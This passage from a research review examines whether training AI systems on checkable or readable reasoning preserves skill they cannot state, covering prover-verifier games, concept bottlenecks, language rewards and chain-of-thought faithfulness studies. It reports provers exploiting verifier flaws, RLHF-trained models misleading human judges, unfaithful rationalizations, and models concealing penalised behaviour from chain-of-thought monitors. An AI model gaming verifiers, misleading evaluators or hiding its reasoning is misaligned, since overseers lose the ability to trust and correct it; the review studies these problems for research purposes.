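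A verifier can be accurate on ordinary solutions and still cause this. Suppose correct solutions typically score 2, nearly all wrong ones score below 0, and one rare kind of wrong solution scores 3. Anyone who tested the verifier on the starting model's solutions would find it excellent. But each time the prover writes the rare kind, training makes that kind more common, until the prover writes little else. The reward would rise steadily throughout, so an overseer who watched only the reward would think the prover was improving.

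The collapse happened because wrong solutions scored higher than right ones and displaced them, not because the verifier rejected skill that the prover couldn't explain. The same could happen to a prover whose skill was entirely explicit. The experiment does show that rewarding convincing reasoning can fail to preserve any kind of competence, since the prover stayed competent only while being right was the easiest way to convince the verifier.

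The design limits what the experiment shows about tacit skill. The verifier had learned from right and wrong final answers and could see the prover's answer, so its score still rewarded accuracy indirectly. An overseer who judged only the quality of the argument would reward accuracy less. The researchers also did not ask the collapsed prover for answers without written solutions. It may still have been able to solve the problems but had no incentive to, just as the sneaky prover could probably have given many of the correct answers it was trained to avoid.

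It is also unclear whether the solutions became more legible to people. In the flawed pilot, human accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds of this training. Another limitation, which Kirchner and colleagues list, is that school arithmetic has few skills that are hard to explain. Their example of a skill that language conveys badly is recognising a face, the same example Polanyi used.

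### A checker that nobody can fool

If flaws in the verifier caused the collapse, a verifier without flaws should prevent it. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) used such a verifier, written by hand. The network had 6.3 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It had to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000 and then prove that its answer was right.

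For 212 and 159, the answer is 53. The proof is a pair of numbers, 1 and −1, and the checker verifies that

1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53

and that 53 divides both 212 and 159. Anything that divides both numbers must also divide the left-hand side, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. The checker is therefore perfectly sound.

Amit and colleagues trained several networks and tested them on 1,000 new pairs:

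| Training | Right answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers with proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reward for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers with proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

In an earlier version of the paper, Amit and colleagues reported 96.7% for the last row. The intermediate steps came from Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly divides one number by another and keeps the remainder. The network was trained on only the first few steps of each calculation, but it also learned to write proofs for pairs that need more steps than that.

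Learning to prove answers lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, so there was almost no legibility tax. The third row is the most informative about tacit competence. After the network learned from proofs, a further 38.5% of its answers were right but unproved. Reinforcement learning then rewarded only accepted proofs, and the share of proved answers rose by 18 points while accuracy stayed the same. As in the run that collapsed, the reward depended only on convincing the verifier, but here only a right answer could convince it.

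The algorithm also trained only on accepted attempts, making them more likely. An algorithm that compares each attempt with a group average would have made unproved answers less likely. There was little conflict between finding answers and proving them, since each pair of numbers has only one right answer, and a reward for proving it reinforces the answer too. Learning by reward alone was slow, with one run taking four million iterations, compared with 100,000 for training on examples of proofs. It also needed a network that could already prove some of its answers, since otherwise there would have been nothing to reward.

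This is articulation only in a limited sense. The network writes its answer before the proof, so the proof cannot have helped produce it and is, strictly speaking, a rationalization, though a valid proof. Networks like this one are better at finding common divisors when the numbers are written in a base with many prime factors. Amit and colleagues used base 210, where the last digit shows whether a number is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. This suggests that the network relies partly on patterns in the digits, which don't appear in the proof.

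The experiment showed that a network can learn to give answers and proofs together. It didn't teach a network with a purely tacit skill to explain itself, since the networks in the first and second rows were trained separately. The method also depends on having a sound checker for the task, which nobody has for heart disease.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

To reduce the accuracy lost when models are trained to write checkable solutions, Kirchner and colleagues proposed having one model find the answer and another write it up. A network that answers before it explains is already close to this arrangement. Kim and Lee tested the two-model version with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as both the solver and the translator, which writes up the solver's answer, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the verifier. Training penalised the translator for changing the solver's answer. A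 "sneaky" translator, which was told the right answer so that it could avoid giving it, tried to get the verifier to accept wrong answers.

| System | Right answers on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover trained in the joint game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation barely changed accuracy. The joint game, a partial replication of the original experiment, produced a larger tax than the original did. Its single prover improved only about a quarter as much as the solver, compared with half in the original.

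That comparison is probably unfair to the joint game. Its prover had no space for notes before writing its proof, and Kim and Lee say this could be another main cause of the tax. They also changed the reward and ended the game after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up. A fairer test would give the single prover private notes and grade only the finished solution.

Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They observe that the translations became shorter and better structured, but in one of their examples the trained translator left out the final addition. The problem was to find how many books a library lent in total, given that it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The solver worked out that 3 × 42 = 126 and 42 + 126 = 168. The untrained translator kept both calculations. After eight rounds of training, the translator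 wrote that the library lent 42 books yesterday and 126 today, and then gave the answer as 168.

The sneaky translator's last solution had the same two steps but gave the answer as 126. The reasoning doesn't show which solution is honest, so the reader has to do the addition to find out which is right. That is easy here, but on a harder problem the missing step might be the one the reader needed most. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a solution can seem coherent from line to line and still skip reasoning that only a strong model could supply.

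The translator only has to keep the solver's answer, so it may replace the solver's reasoning entirely. In mathematics, this is harmless if the new argument is complete.

It matters more when the reasons support a conclusion without proving it. Suppose a translator has to justify EchoNext's verdicts, and there are ten signs of heart disease, each of which appears on 20% of healthy people's ECGs. If the signs are independent, about 89% of healthy people have at least one, so the translator could almost always cite a real sign to justify a mistaken verdict of disease. A cardiologist who checked the trace would find the sign but learn very little about the patient.

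A sneaky translator would offer some protection by citing such signs for wrong verdicts until the verifier learned to ignore them. But if EchoNext was right because of a pattern that nobody can name, the honest translator could then cite only signs that the verifier had learned to ignore. Splitting the work would still preserve the solver's skill, because the solver's reward never depends on the translation, but it would not make every correct verdict checkable.

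### Larger tests in 2025 and 2026

Later projects have moved to harder mathematics. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a language model to write full proofs, using another language model's judgement of them as the reward. A proof has no separate final answer that a program could compare with an answer key, so only the stated reasoning can be rewarded. As the prover improves, the developers use more compute to check its hardest proofs and train the verifier on the results. This resembles the successive rounds of the earlier game and carries the same risk, that the prover may improve beyond what the verifier can check.

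*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), from NVIDIA and two research institutions, found that reinforcement learning improved language models' scores on the usual measures of proof judging, but did not make them better at picking out solutions with correct final answers. The researchers concluded that current models often reward a solution for its style or for following the expected procedure even when the mathematics is invalid. Such a verifier could penalize a prover in training for using a correct but unusual method, and reward it for a mistake that looks conventional.

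Other experiments keep the reward for right answers and add further rewards. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured how much a model's answer depends on its chain of thought by cutting the chain short at different points and checking whether the answer changed. On some tasks, the answer rarely changed. Training models on those tasks without any chain of thought improved accuracy about as much as training with one, which suggests that the models had never needed the text. Adding rewards for reasoning that affected the answer and that a reader could verify improved both qualities without reducing final accuracy.

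That result is more relevant to rationalization than most, because a derivation that plays no part in producing the answer should earn little under such a reward. A model could still make its answer depend on the text by stating the answer early in it, so the measure does not guarantee that the stated reasons are the real ones.

*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) still bases the reward on the final answer but changes how the model produces its attempts. A strong model trains alongside a weaker one that writes part of the reasoning. If the strong model writes something the weaker model can't continue, the attempt is more likely to fail. On competition mathematics, the strong model did as well alone as one trained in the standard way, and it kept nearly all of that performance when the weaker model took over half the reasoning.

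So there was no legibility tax on these problems, which are much harder than the ones in the original game. The strong model can also keep a tacit skill, since a right answer earns full reward whether or not anybody can follow the reasoning. But the researchers measured legibility by how well the weaker model could predict the strong model's text. A familiar-sounding rationalization would be easy to predict, and the weaker model could continue from it without detecting that the strong model had reached the answer another way.

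## Experiments that restrict or reward the wording of reasoning

A written solution can skip steps or try several methods, so it is hard to tell how much of a model's skill gets into it. Concept bottleneck models, a kind of image classifier, are easier to study because their answers depend entirely on a very short form of stated reasoning. A concept network scores a picture on a fixed list of human-named concepts, such as "bone spur" or "black wings", and a decision network reaches its answer from those scores without access to the picture.

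### Deciding through named concepts

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built such classifiers for two tasks. The first task was to grade knee arthritis from about 36,000 X-rays, using ten signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. The second was to identify which of 200 species each bird belonged to in 11,788 photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

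In the strict versions, the concept network learns only to predict the concepts. In the joint version, both networks learn together to make this sum small:

error on the answer + *λ* × error on the concepts

When *λ* is small, the concept network can adjust its scores to help the decision network. For the birds, *λ* was 0.01.

| Version | Error in knee grade | Wrong species | Wrong bird attributes |
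|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, decisions learned from true concepts | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Strict, decisions learned from predicted scores | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% | – |

The knee classifier did no worse when it had to use the ten signs. But radiologists assign the grade from those same signs, so a person could always derive the right answer in words. A person may not be able to do that for EchoNext's task.

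The strict versions misclassified six or seven more bird photographs in 100 than the standard network did. The vocabulary doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, because accuracy rose well above the standard network's when Koh and colleagues simulated an expert who corrected some of the concept scores. Reading the attributes from the photograph was harder. The strict versions got 3.4% of them wrong, or about four of a bird's 112 attributes on average. The standard network didn't have to name any attributes, and when the researchers tried to read them off its internal activity, 9.3% came out wrong. Its skill at telling species apart was partly tacit, even though an adequate vocabulary existed.

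Even when a network scores an attribute accurately, it may not be detecting that attribute in the image. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes by majority vote, so a crow with its wings out of view is still labelled black-winged. A network could get that attribute right by recognising the crow first. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that the concepts learned by trained concept networks did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

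### How extra information gets through

Most concept scores are numbers between 0 and 1, and the decision network can use their exact values. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that these values can carry information that the concept labels do not. They removed every 4 and 5 from a collection of handwritten digits and trained a concept network to score only "is a 4" and "is a 5". The correct label for both concepts was then "no" for every picture, so the labels gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. A decision network that saw only the two scores still classified digits as odd or even with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

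This happens because a score reflects how closely a picture resembles a 4 or a 5, and other digits resemble them to different degrees. Nobody had trained the concept network to help tell odd numbers from even ones. The extra information, which researchers call leakage, was a by-product of learning the concepts.

Leakage can grow when the concept network is also trained on the final answer. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent numbers, and the task was to predict whether at least two were positive. The classifier had concept labels for only two of the numbers. If those two have the same sign, they determine the answer. Otherwise, the answer depends on the third, unlabeled number.

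The researchers measured success by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. A network that used the two true labels reached 0.875, the highest AUC those labels allow. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999. Each of its two scores had picked up information about the third number. Adding a spare, unnamed score didn't solve the problem, because the information about the third number did not reliably move into it.

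A doctor who saw such scores might overestimate how much information the named concepts contain. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a classifier whose "increased tremors" score predicts Parkinson's disease well, although tremors may have little connection with the disease in the data. This is close to rationalization, except that the score, though falsely named, does help produce the answer.

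Rounding every score to yes or no removes most of the room for extra information. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports a test of this with deliberately useless concepts, in which accuracy fell to about 50%, as expected. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can reveal more about the pictures than one would expect. Ten such answers can sort pictures into 1,024 groups.

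Researchers can also test for leakage directly. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept labels among the training pictures and retrains the classifier. The labels then carry no information about the pictures, so a classifier that still does well must get its information some other way. The paper's new design showed no sign of leakage. An older one, LF-CBM, leaked strongly because its decision layer used information about the answer contained in the exact values of the scores.

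### A defence of leakage

Developers usually treat leakage as a fault. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some of it is worth having. A score *Ĉ* for concept *C* leaks information about the answer *Y* when

*I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*)

where *I* measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. If the list of concepts is incomplete, a classifier that uses only the list cannot use anything else in the picture. Complete lists are rare, since people would have to foresee every concept that might matter and then label thousands of pictures with each one.

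A strict bottleneck with only 22 of the bird attributes identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A version with 500 additional unnamed channels identified 73.3%, and it predicted the 22 named attributes almost as well as the strict version.

Adding extra channels, without any other change, can lead the decision network to ignore the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga prevented this by also penalising wrong answers that the classifier gave after all the named concepts had been set to their true values. Correcting a named concept then improved the final answer, as it should if the classifier uses that concept. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the five channels with the largest weights were the same as in the strict classifier, compared with only two without the extra penalty.

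This overlap does not show that the predictions depended mostly on the named concepts. The strict classifier had the same 22 concepts and misclassified 26 more birds per 100, so information from outside the list must account for much of the gap, perhaps through many small weights. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that experts' explanations are often partial too, and that a strict classifier with an incomplete list can be much less accurate without explaining any more.

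Unnamed channels are at least easier for an overseer to notice than extra information inside a score called "black wings". They preserve tacit skill without attaching a false reason to it, but they would also preserve reliance on one hospital's recording machine. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern, though not one specific to concept bottlenecks.

### Rudin's objection

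In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people don't usually have to give up accuracy to get a model they can understand, especially when the data is organised into meaningful features such as a person's age. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, requires more than 130 inputs. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, predicts equally well.

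An understandable model can even become more accurate. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where the algorithms' results differed by at most 1% on the same data. Because people could understand the models, they found mistakes in the data and false assumptions about how it was produced. Fixing these improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm had.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why simple models are often as accurate as complex ones. When outcomes are partly random, many quite different models predict them about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. If there are enough good models, some of them are likely to be simple. The argument doesn't extend to every task. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so the answer involves little randomness, and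 Rudin acknowledges that very complex networks dominate computer vision and language processing.

Later measurements are consistent with this. Heile, Seltzer and McTavish (2026), in *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability*, observe that a single well-optimised decision tree can match a complex model mainly on noisy data, and that combinations of many trees are often more accurate on other data. Their method uses small trees to decide most cases and passes the rest on, if necessary to an opaque model. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the most accurate opaque model had an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an interpretable one.

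Where Rudin is right, an overseer who insists on readable rules loses little tacit skill. An ECG is a harder case because it is a raw signal rather than a table of meaningful features. EchoNext also outperformed the cardiologists, which suggests that the features cardiologists can name leave out something useful.

### Reasoning in one language

Language models have no fixed list of concepts, but developers can still restrict the words they use. One of the mildest restrictions is DeepSeek's reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language:

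language reward = words in the target language / all words

When DeepSeek trained R1, it added to the other rewards one equal to the fraction of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. A chain of thought with 400 words, 20 of them in the wrong language, earned 0.95.

R1 and R1-Zero differed in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of the language reward. *DeepSeek-R1* therefore describes an ablation in which a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model was trained with and without the reward. Without it, the model increasingly mixed languages as training went on. With it, the model's chains of thought stayed in one language, and it performed about as well in mathematics but slightly worse in programming.

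The small drop in performance looks more like the loss of a convenient notation than of a skill. The reward counts words and does not depend on whether the reasoning is complete or true, so an invented derivation in fluent English receives the full reward. It creates no incentive for a model to abandon knowledge that it cannot explain. DeepSeek did not test whether performance recovered when the trained model was free to mix languages again, which would have helped show whether a skill had been lost.

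*Think Natively* (2025) reports a clearer trade-off. The researchers trained a model to answer questions in several languages and to reason in the language of the question. Without the reward for keeping to that language, the model was more accurate but answered everything in English. It was evidently better at reasoning in English, and the language reward kept it from using that ability fully.

In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) restricted QwQ-32B-Preview to Chinese without training it. Without this restriction, the model mixed Chinese and English in 77% of its answers to Chinese versions of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500. The researchers removed all English words from the tokens the model could choose next, but left mathematical notation available. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points.

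The network was the same with and without the restriction, so this loss cannot mean that the model lost skill, only that the restriction stopped it from using some of its skill. Part of the benefit of mixing languages may be purely notational. The model tended to write "undefined" in English, and the Chinese alternatives are more ambiguous and take twice as many tokens. A reader who knows both languages could follow the mixed version just as well, perhaps better.

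On fill-in questions from the Chinese university entrance examination, the result was reversed, and the model did better when restricted to Chinese than when free to switch languages. The researchers suspect that the model had been trained on many such questions in Chinese but still tended to switch to English. They trained a small network to predict from the model's internal activity whether a switch would help. Using these predictions to guide switching raised accuracy by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 points on the examination questions, though the gains varied considerably across splits of the data.

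They also acknowledge that banning words may hurt a model's performance merely because the model isn't used to the ban. When a sentence was leading to an English term, the model has to finish it another way. A model trained under the restriction could learn to phrase things differently, which may be why DeepSeek's reward lowered performance so little.

Rewards for right answers seem to encourage mixing languages. In a small model that the researchers studied, mixing increased during training, and mixed attempts did better than single-language attempts at the same problems. The comparison between released models is less clear, because R1 mixed languages on 27% of the Chinese problems and R1-Zero on only 11%, even though R1 was the one with the language reward. The researchers think their method of generating the text may explain why this result differs from DeepSeek's account.

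The language a model reasons in may affect which problems it can solve. In *x1*, Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026) taught models to reason in any of 30 languages, using translations of the models' own reasoning. They then trained the models to choose between English and another language for each question, based on which had produced the better answer. A 4-billion-parameter model could solve between 3% and 9% of grade-school mathematics problems by reasoning in another language when its English reasoning failed.

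Ye and colleagues conclude that larger models gain less from switching languages in mathematics, but that reasoning in a culture's own language still helps them recall facts about that culture. If so, an English-only rule could make some knowledge harder to reach, even though it is still in the network. However, on questions about food customs, letting models choose their language raised accuracy by 4.4 points for the 4-billion-parameter model but by only 0.7 points for the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters.

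### Useful reasoning and readable reasoning

A chain of thought in a single language can still be hard to follow. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared how much models learned from different kinds of written reasoning with how people rated them. The questions were about which events happened at the same time, and a short passage supplied the facts. Four small language models learned to imitate one of these:

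- R1's own chains of thought, where they led to the right answer
- summaries of those chains of thought in under 100 words
- explanations that another model wrote afterwards
- correct reasoning that a program produced by picking out the relevant facts

Three of the four models answered most accurately after learning from R1's chains of thought, while the program's reasoning was among the least useful for training. But people found the program's reasoning easier to follow. Twenty-five people rated each kind on a five-point scale for whether they could follow each step without confusion, and R1's text scored about 3.5 while the program's scored 4.8. They also found R1's text far more tiring to read. DeepSeek had rewarded R1 for readability, but this evidently had not made its text easy to follow, at least for these readers.

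None of the models lost a skill in this experiment, since each copy learned from only one kind of text. The experiment also doesn't show that illegibility itself was useful. R1's chains of thought contain false starts, checks and intermediate results, while the program's reasoning contains only the facts needed for the answer. A model may learn more from R1's longer text because it includes more of the work. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare legible and illegible versions of the same content.

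Bhambri and colleagues suggest using chains of thought only to improve performance, and giving people separate explanations. That would avoid any loss in performance from making the chains of thought readable, but the explanations might not match the reasoning, as with a separate solver and translator.

### Rewarding approval

Rewarding human approval is riskier than rewarding a choice of language, because people may approve of wrong answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people like. Participants had three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. Participants accepted wrong answers more often after it, by 24% for questions about a long passage and by 18% for programming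 tasks.

This resembles the run in which Kirchner and colleagues rewarded only convincingness, but here the people themselves were misled. Readers' ability to judge the answers declined, while notation and demonstrated skill did not. The experiment measured convincing arguments for wrong answers, so it does not show how often the models also invented reasons for right ones.

DeepSeek had a related problem with a reward model that scored R1's answers for helpfulness. The scores rose while performance in programming competitions fell. DeepSeek responded by using rewards based on people's preferences only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps. The helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, to minimize interference with the underlying reasoning.

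The harmlessness reward model, however, also read the reasoning. A known risk of penalising reasoning is that the model can continue a behaviour but stop disclosing it, as OpenAI found in *CoT Monitoring* when training penalised certain thoughts.

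## Studies of skill that a model uses but does not state

Training on stated reasoning can remove or disguise a tacit skill only if the model has one. EchoNext has one but cannot produce text, so it has no stated reasoning to compare with its methods. Researchers can make that comparison with language models by examining a model's internal activity, or by changing a detail in the question and checking whether the answer changes while the stated reasons stay the same.

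### How Claude adds

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two calculations that Claude 3.5 Haiku runs in parallel to work out 36 + 59 when it has to answer immediately. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other finds that the last digit is 5, because 6 + 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

When the researchers asked the model how it got its answer, it described the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. But the internal activity behind the answer showed the two parallel calculations.

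The model uses the same skill in tasks that are not presented as arithmetic. An internal feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the year in which volume 36 of a journal appeared. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

So language models can have tacit skills too. This skill is tacit only in the mildest sense, because the researchers could describe it in a few sentences once they found it.

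Other models also add in ways that schools don't teach. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, a curve shaped like a spiral staircase. The models add with a procedure similar to turning a clock hand. If the hand starts at 9 and moves forward five hours, it ends at 2, which is 14 minus a full turn of 12. On a helix, the height shows how many full turns have been made.

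A false description of a skill can also hide where the skill fails. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) studied models that write sums from left to right, so they must predict each carry before writing the digits that determine it. All the pretrained models in the study looked only one digit ahead. In 147 + 255, such a model would add the middle digits to get 9, predict no carry, and start its answer with 3 instead of 4. These mistakes become much more common when a sum has more than two numbers. Someone who believed the model carried digits the way children are taught to would not expect these mistakes.

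### Rationalization or missing self-knowledge

Claude's description of carrying partly fits the definition of rationalization, because it justifies an answer that the network reached another way. But the word also implies that the answer shaped the reasons, and the addition study gives no evidence of that. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, and learned to do arithmetic separately, without being shown a method. If so, the model is like Polanyi's cyclist, and would describe carrying no matter how it had done the sum.

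Another of Anthropic's experiments is a clearer case of rationalization. The researchers asked the model for the cosine of a large number, which it cannot easily compute, and gave it a hint about the answer. The model sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find intermediate steps that led to it. Without a hint, the model sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When the problem needed only the square root of 0.64, the model's internal activity matched its written steps.

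*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) defines post-hoc reasoning as text that a model writes after it has settled on a conclusion, and looks for it by cutting the chain of thought short. Post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful. For example, a model that really had added by carrying could settle on 95 first and then truthfully describe what it did.

The difference between rationalization and missing self-knowledge affects which false explanations an overseer can attribute to training. A model that lacks self-knowledge gives false explanations even before anyone rewards them. Rewarding plausible explanations would preserve the one about carrying, which a teacher would give full marks, but would not have created it. To find out whether training taught a model to invent reasons, researchers need to know how often it invented them before training.

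Anthropic's tracing method is too slow to provide such a count. It takes a few hours of human work to understand how a model processes a prompt of a few dozen words, and even then the method captures only a fraction of the computation.

### Opposite questions with the same answer

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used a test that is easy to run on thousands of questions. They asked models each question in two opposite forms, so that the correct answer to one was yes and to the other no. For instance, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no 99% of the time, and in one typical answer it reasoned correctly that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the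 river, it also answered no 63% of the time. In one such answer, it argued that places on different continents are not south of each other in any practical sense.

The researchers wrote 4,834 pairs of questions about such things as the positions of places and the release dates of films, and sampled ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if three conditions held:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
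- The model leaned towards yes or towards no on that whole type of question.
- The question it got wrong more often was the one whose correct answer went against this leaning.

GPT-4o-mini gave unfaithful answers to 13.5% of the pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku to 7.4%. Models that reason at length before answering did so much less often. DeepSeek-R1 gave unfaithful answers to 0.37% of the pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with only a short amount of reasoning allowed, to just two pairs.

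The stated reasons may have been rationalizations of a leaning towards yes or no, or the wording of a question may affect which facts the model recalls. For example, a model that gives a film two different release dates may be justifying an answer it has already settled on, or it may have recalled a different date each time. Arcuschin and colleagues think rationalization is more likely, partly because they could detect some of the leaning in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

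The unstated influence in this experiment is a bias rather than a skill, since it makes the answers worse. The researchers' work on hard mathematics problems is more relevant to tacit competence. Models sometimes used a clearly illogical step to reach a correct answer and presented the result as if they had proved it. When the researchers showed a model the same step separately, it classified the step as illogical. A model that reaches a correct answer this way may have a skill it cannot express, or it may have guessed well or seen the answer in training.

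A model can give unfaithful answers without being trained on explanations. Llama 3.1 70B, which had learned only to predict text, gave unfaithful answers to 3.25% of the pairs. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which developers had also trained to follow instructions, did so for 2.09%.

### When the model needs its chain of thought

A model can answer many of these questions without writing anything, so its chain of thought may not affect its answer. Emmons and colleagues argued that this explains most known failures of monitoring. In their view, a chain of thought may be a rationalization unless the model needs it, in which case it can be monitored.

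Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, object that a model may need the text for one part of a task and not for another. They distinguish four levels of necessity, which they illustrate with a medical diagnosis that depends partly on the patient's age:

| Level | What the model needs the text for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Perhaps nothing | The diagnosis is easy enough to make at once |
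| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model must first convert laboratory values into familiar units, but can take age into account in a single step afterwards |
| 2 | Using the patient's age | Age subtly biases the written working and cannot affect the answer separately |
| 3 | Sustained work on the patient's age | The model must spend many steps in a row mainly on age |

Their main experiment used an old set of thyroid cases. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, had to choose among ten conditions on the basis of 22 items of information, such as hormone levels, medication, age and sex. To measure the influence of one item, the researchers deleted the sentence that contained it and compared how often the model then reached the correct diagnosis. They calculated

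*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

where *p*₁ is the rate of correct diagnoses with the item and *p*₀ is the rate without it. Suppose the model is right in 500 of 1,000 attempts when the prompt gives the patient's sex, and in 400 of 1,000 when it does not. At least 100 of the 500 correct diagnoses then depended on the patient's sex, so *R* is 0.2. The true share could be higher, because the model may also have used sex in cases that it could have solved without it.

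Another language model read the chains of thought and judged whether each item played a part in the reasoning. Merely repeating that the patient was a woman did not count. The score was the share of correct attempts that used the item in their stated reasoning, divided by *R* and capped at 1. If five of the 500 correct chains of thought gave sex as a reason, the score would be 0.01 / 0.2, or 0.05.

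To make sure the model needed its chain of thought, the researchers kept only cases in which it had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis immediately. They also required the item to raise the rate of correct diagnoses by more than eight percentage points. They used one batch of 1,000 chains of thought to select cases and another to calculate the scores, to avoid favouring cases where an item looked influential by luck.

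The model almost never stated the influence of two items. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct diagnoses, and an entry called "query on thyroxine", which concerns treatment with thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. In another set of medical cases, the model used the patient's age and sex much more often than it stated. When it guessed an athlete's Olympic sport, it seemed to leave the influence of the host city partly unstated, but this could have been due to chance.

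The percentages are averages over the selected cases, so they don't mean that sex influenced 19% of all the model's thyroid diagnoses. The selection also left out cases where knowing the patient's sex made the model's diagnosis worse. A model that favoured one condition in women would be right more often about women who had it but wrong more often about women who did not. The experiment therefore shows that the model used information it did not state and that this helped in some cases, but not that it improved the model's diagnoses overall.

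### How the influence gets in

The patient's sex might have affected the diagnosis directly, rather than through the written reasoning. The model could do the difficult part in writing and then adjust its answer for a woman without saying so. To test this, Bürger and colleagues took chains of thought that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex, and found the earliest point after which its preferred diagnosis no longer changed. They froze the text up to that point, along with the network's internal record of it, then added the patient's sex to the prompt and made the model answer immediately.

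Adding the patient's sex at the end had about 7% of the effect on accuracy that it had when the model knew it from the start. For the thyroxine entry, the figure was 14%. Most of the influence therefore came through the written reasoning, even though that reasoning almost never mentioned either detail.

One possible explanation is that the patient's sex slightly biased many steps of the reasoning. Another is that the model compared laboratory values with the normal range for women without saying so. A doctor might also leave this out, and the conclusion would still follow from the values. A third is that the model reasoned about sex internally without writing any of it down. The experiment cannot distinguish among these explanations.

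Bürger and colleagues found failures of this kind in four models, the largest with 31 billion parameters. The experiments took about 5,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, which ruled out larger models. A model could also get full marks by listing every item as a reason, so a developer who used the score as a reward might get long lists of irrelevant reasons.

The results are compatible with a weaker version of Emmons and colleagues' claim. Bürger and colleagues expect a chain of thought to become monitorable if the model has to work on the relevant property for enough consecutive steps. Recognising a disease from a faint pattern may never take that many steps, so a skill like EchoNext's could remain unstated even if they are right.

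### Learning a behaviour without its description

In Yan and Hewitt's experiments, models learned behaviour during training that they did not state in their chains of thought, even though nobody graded those chains of thought. The monitor that read them missed most of this behaviour. A more capable monitor helped only a little, and it made no difference in the task where the model learned to prefer answers from Gemini, because those chains of thought rarely discussed which company's model had written an answer. In some of the programming runs, the chain of thought shrank to short phrases such as "Output code".

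The prompts had asked for the opposite of what the reward favoured. To test whether this conflict was necessary for the models to learn a behaviour they didn't state, Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt and trained the models again with the reward for exceeding that limit. Monitorability fell for two models and rose for the third, which had begun to list many topics for its answer to cover. A model can therefore learn a behaviour it doesn't state even when the prompt doesn't contradict the reward.

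Yan and Hewitt also gave an untrained model some of the trained models' chains of thought and had it write the answers. In the length task, chains that only listed many topics made the untrained model exceed the word limit almost as often as chains that stated the aim. As in the thyroid cases, the text affected the result without stating what caused it.

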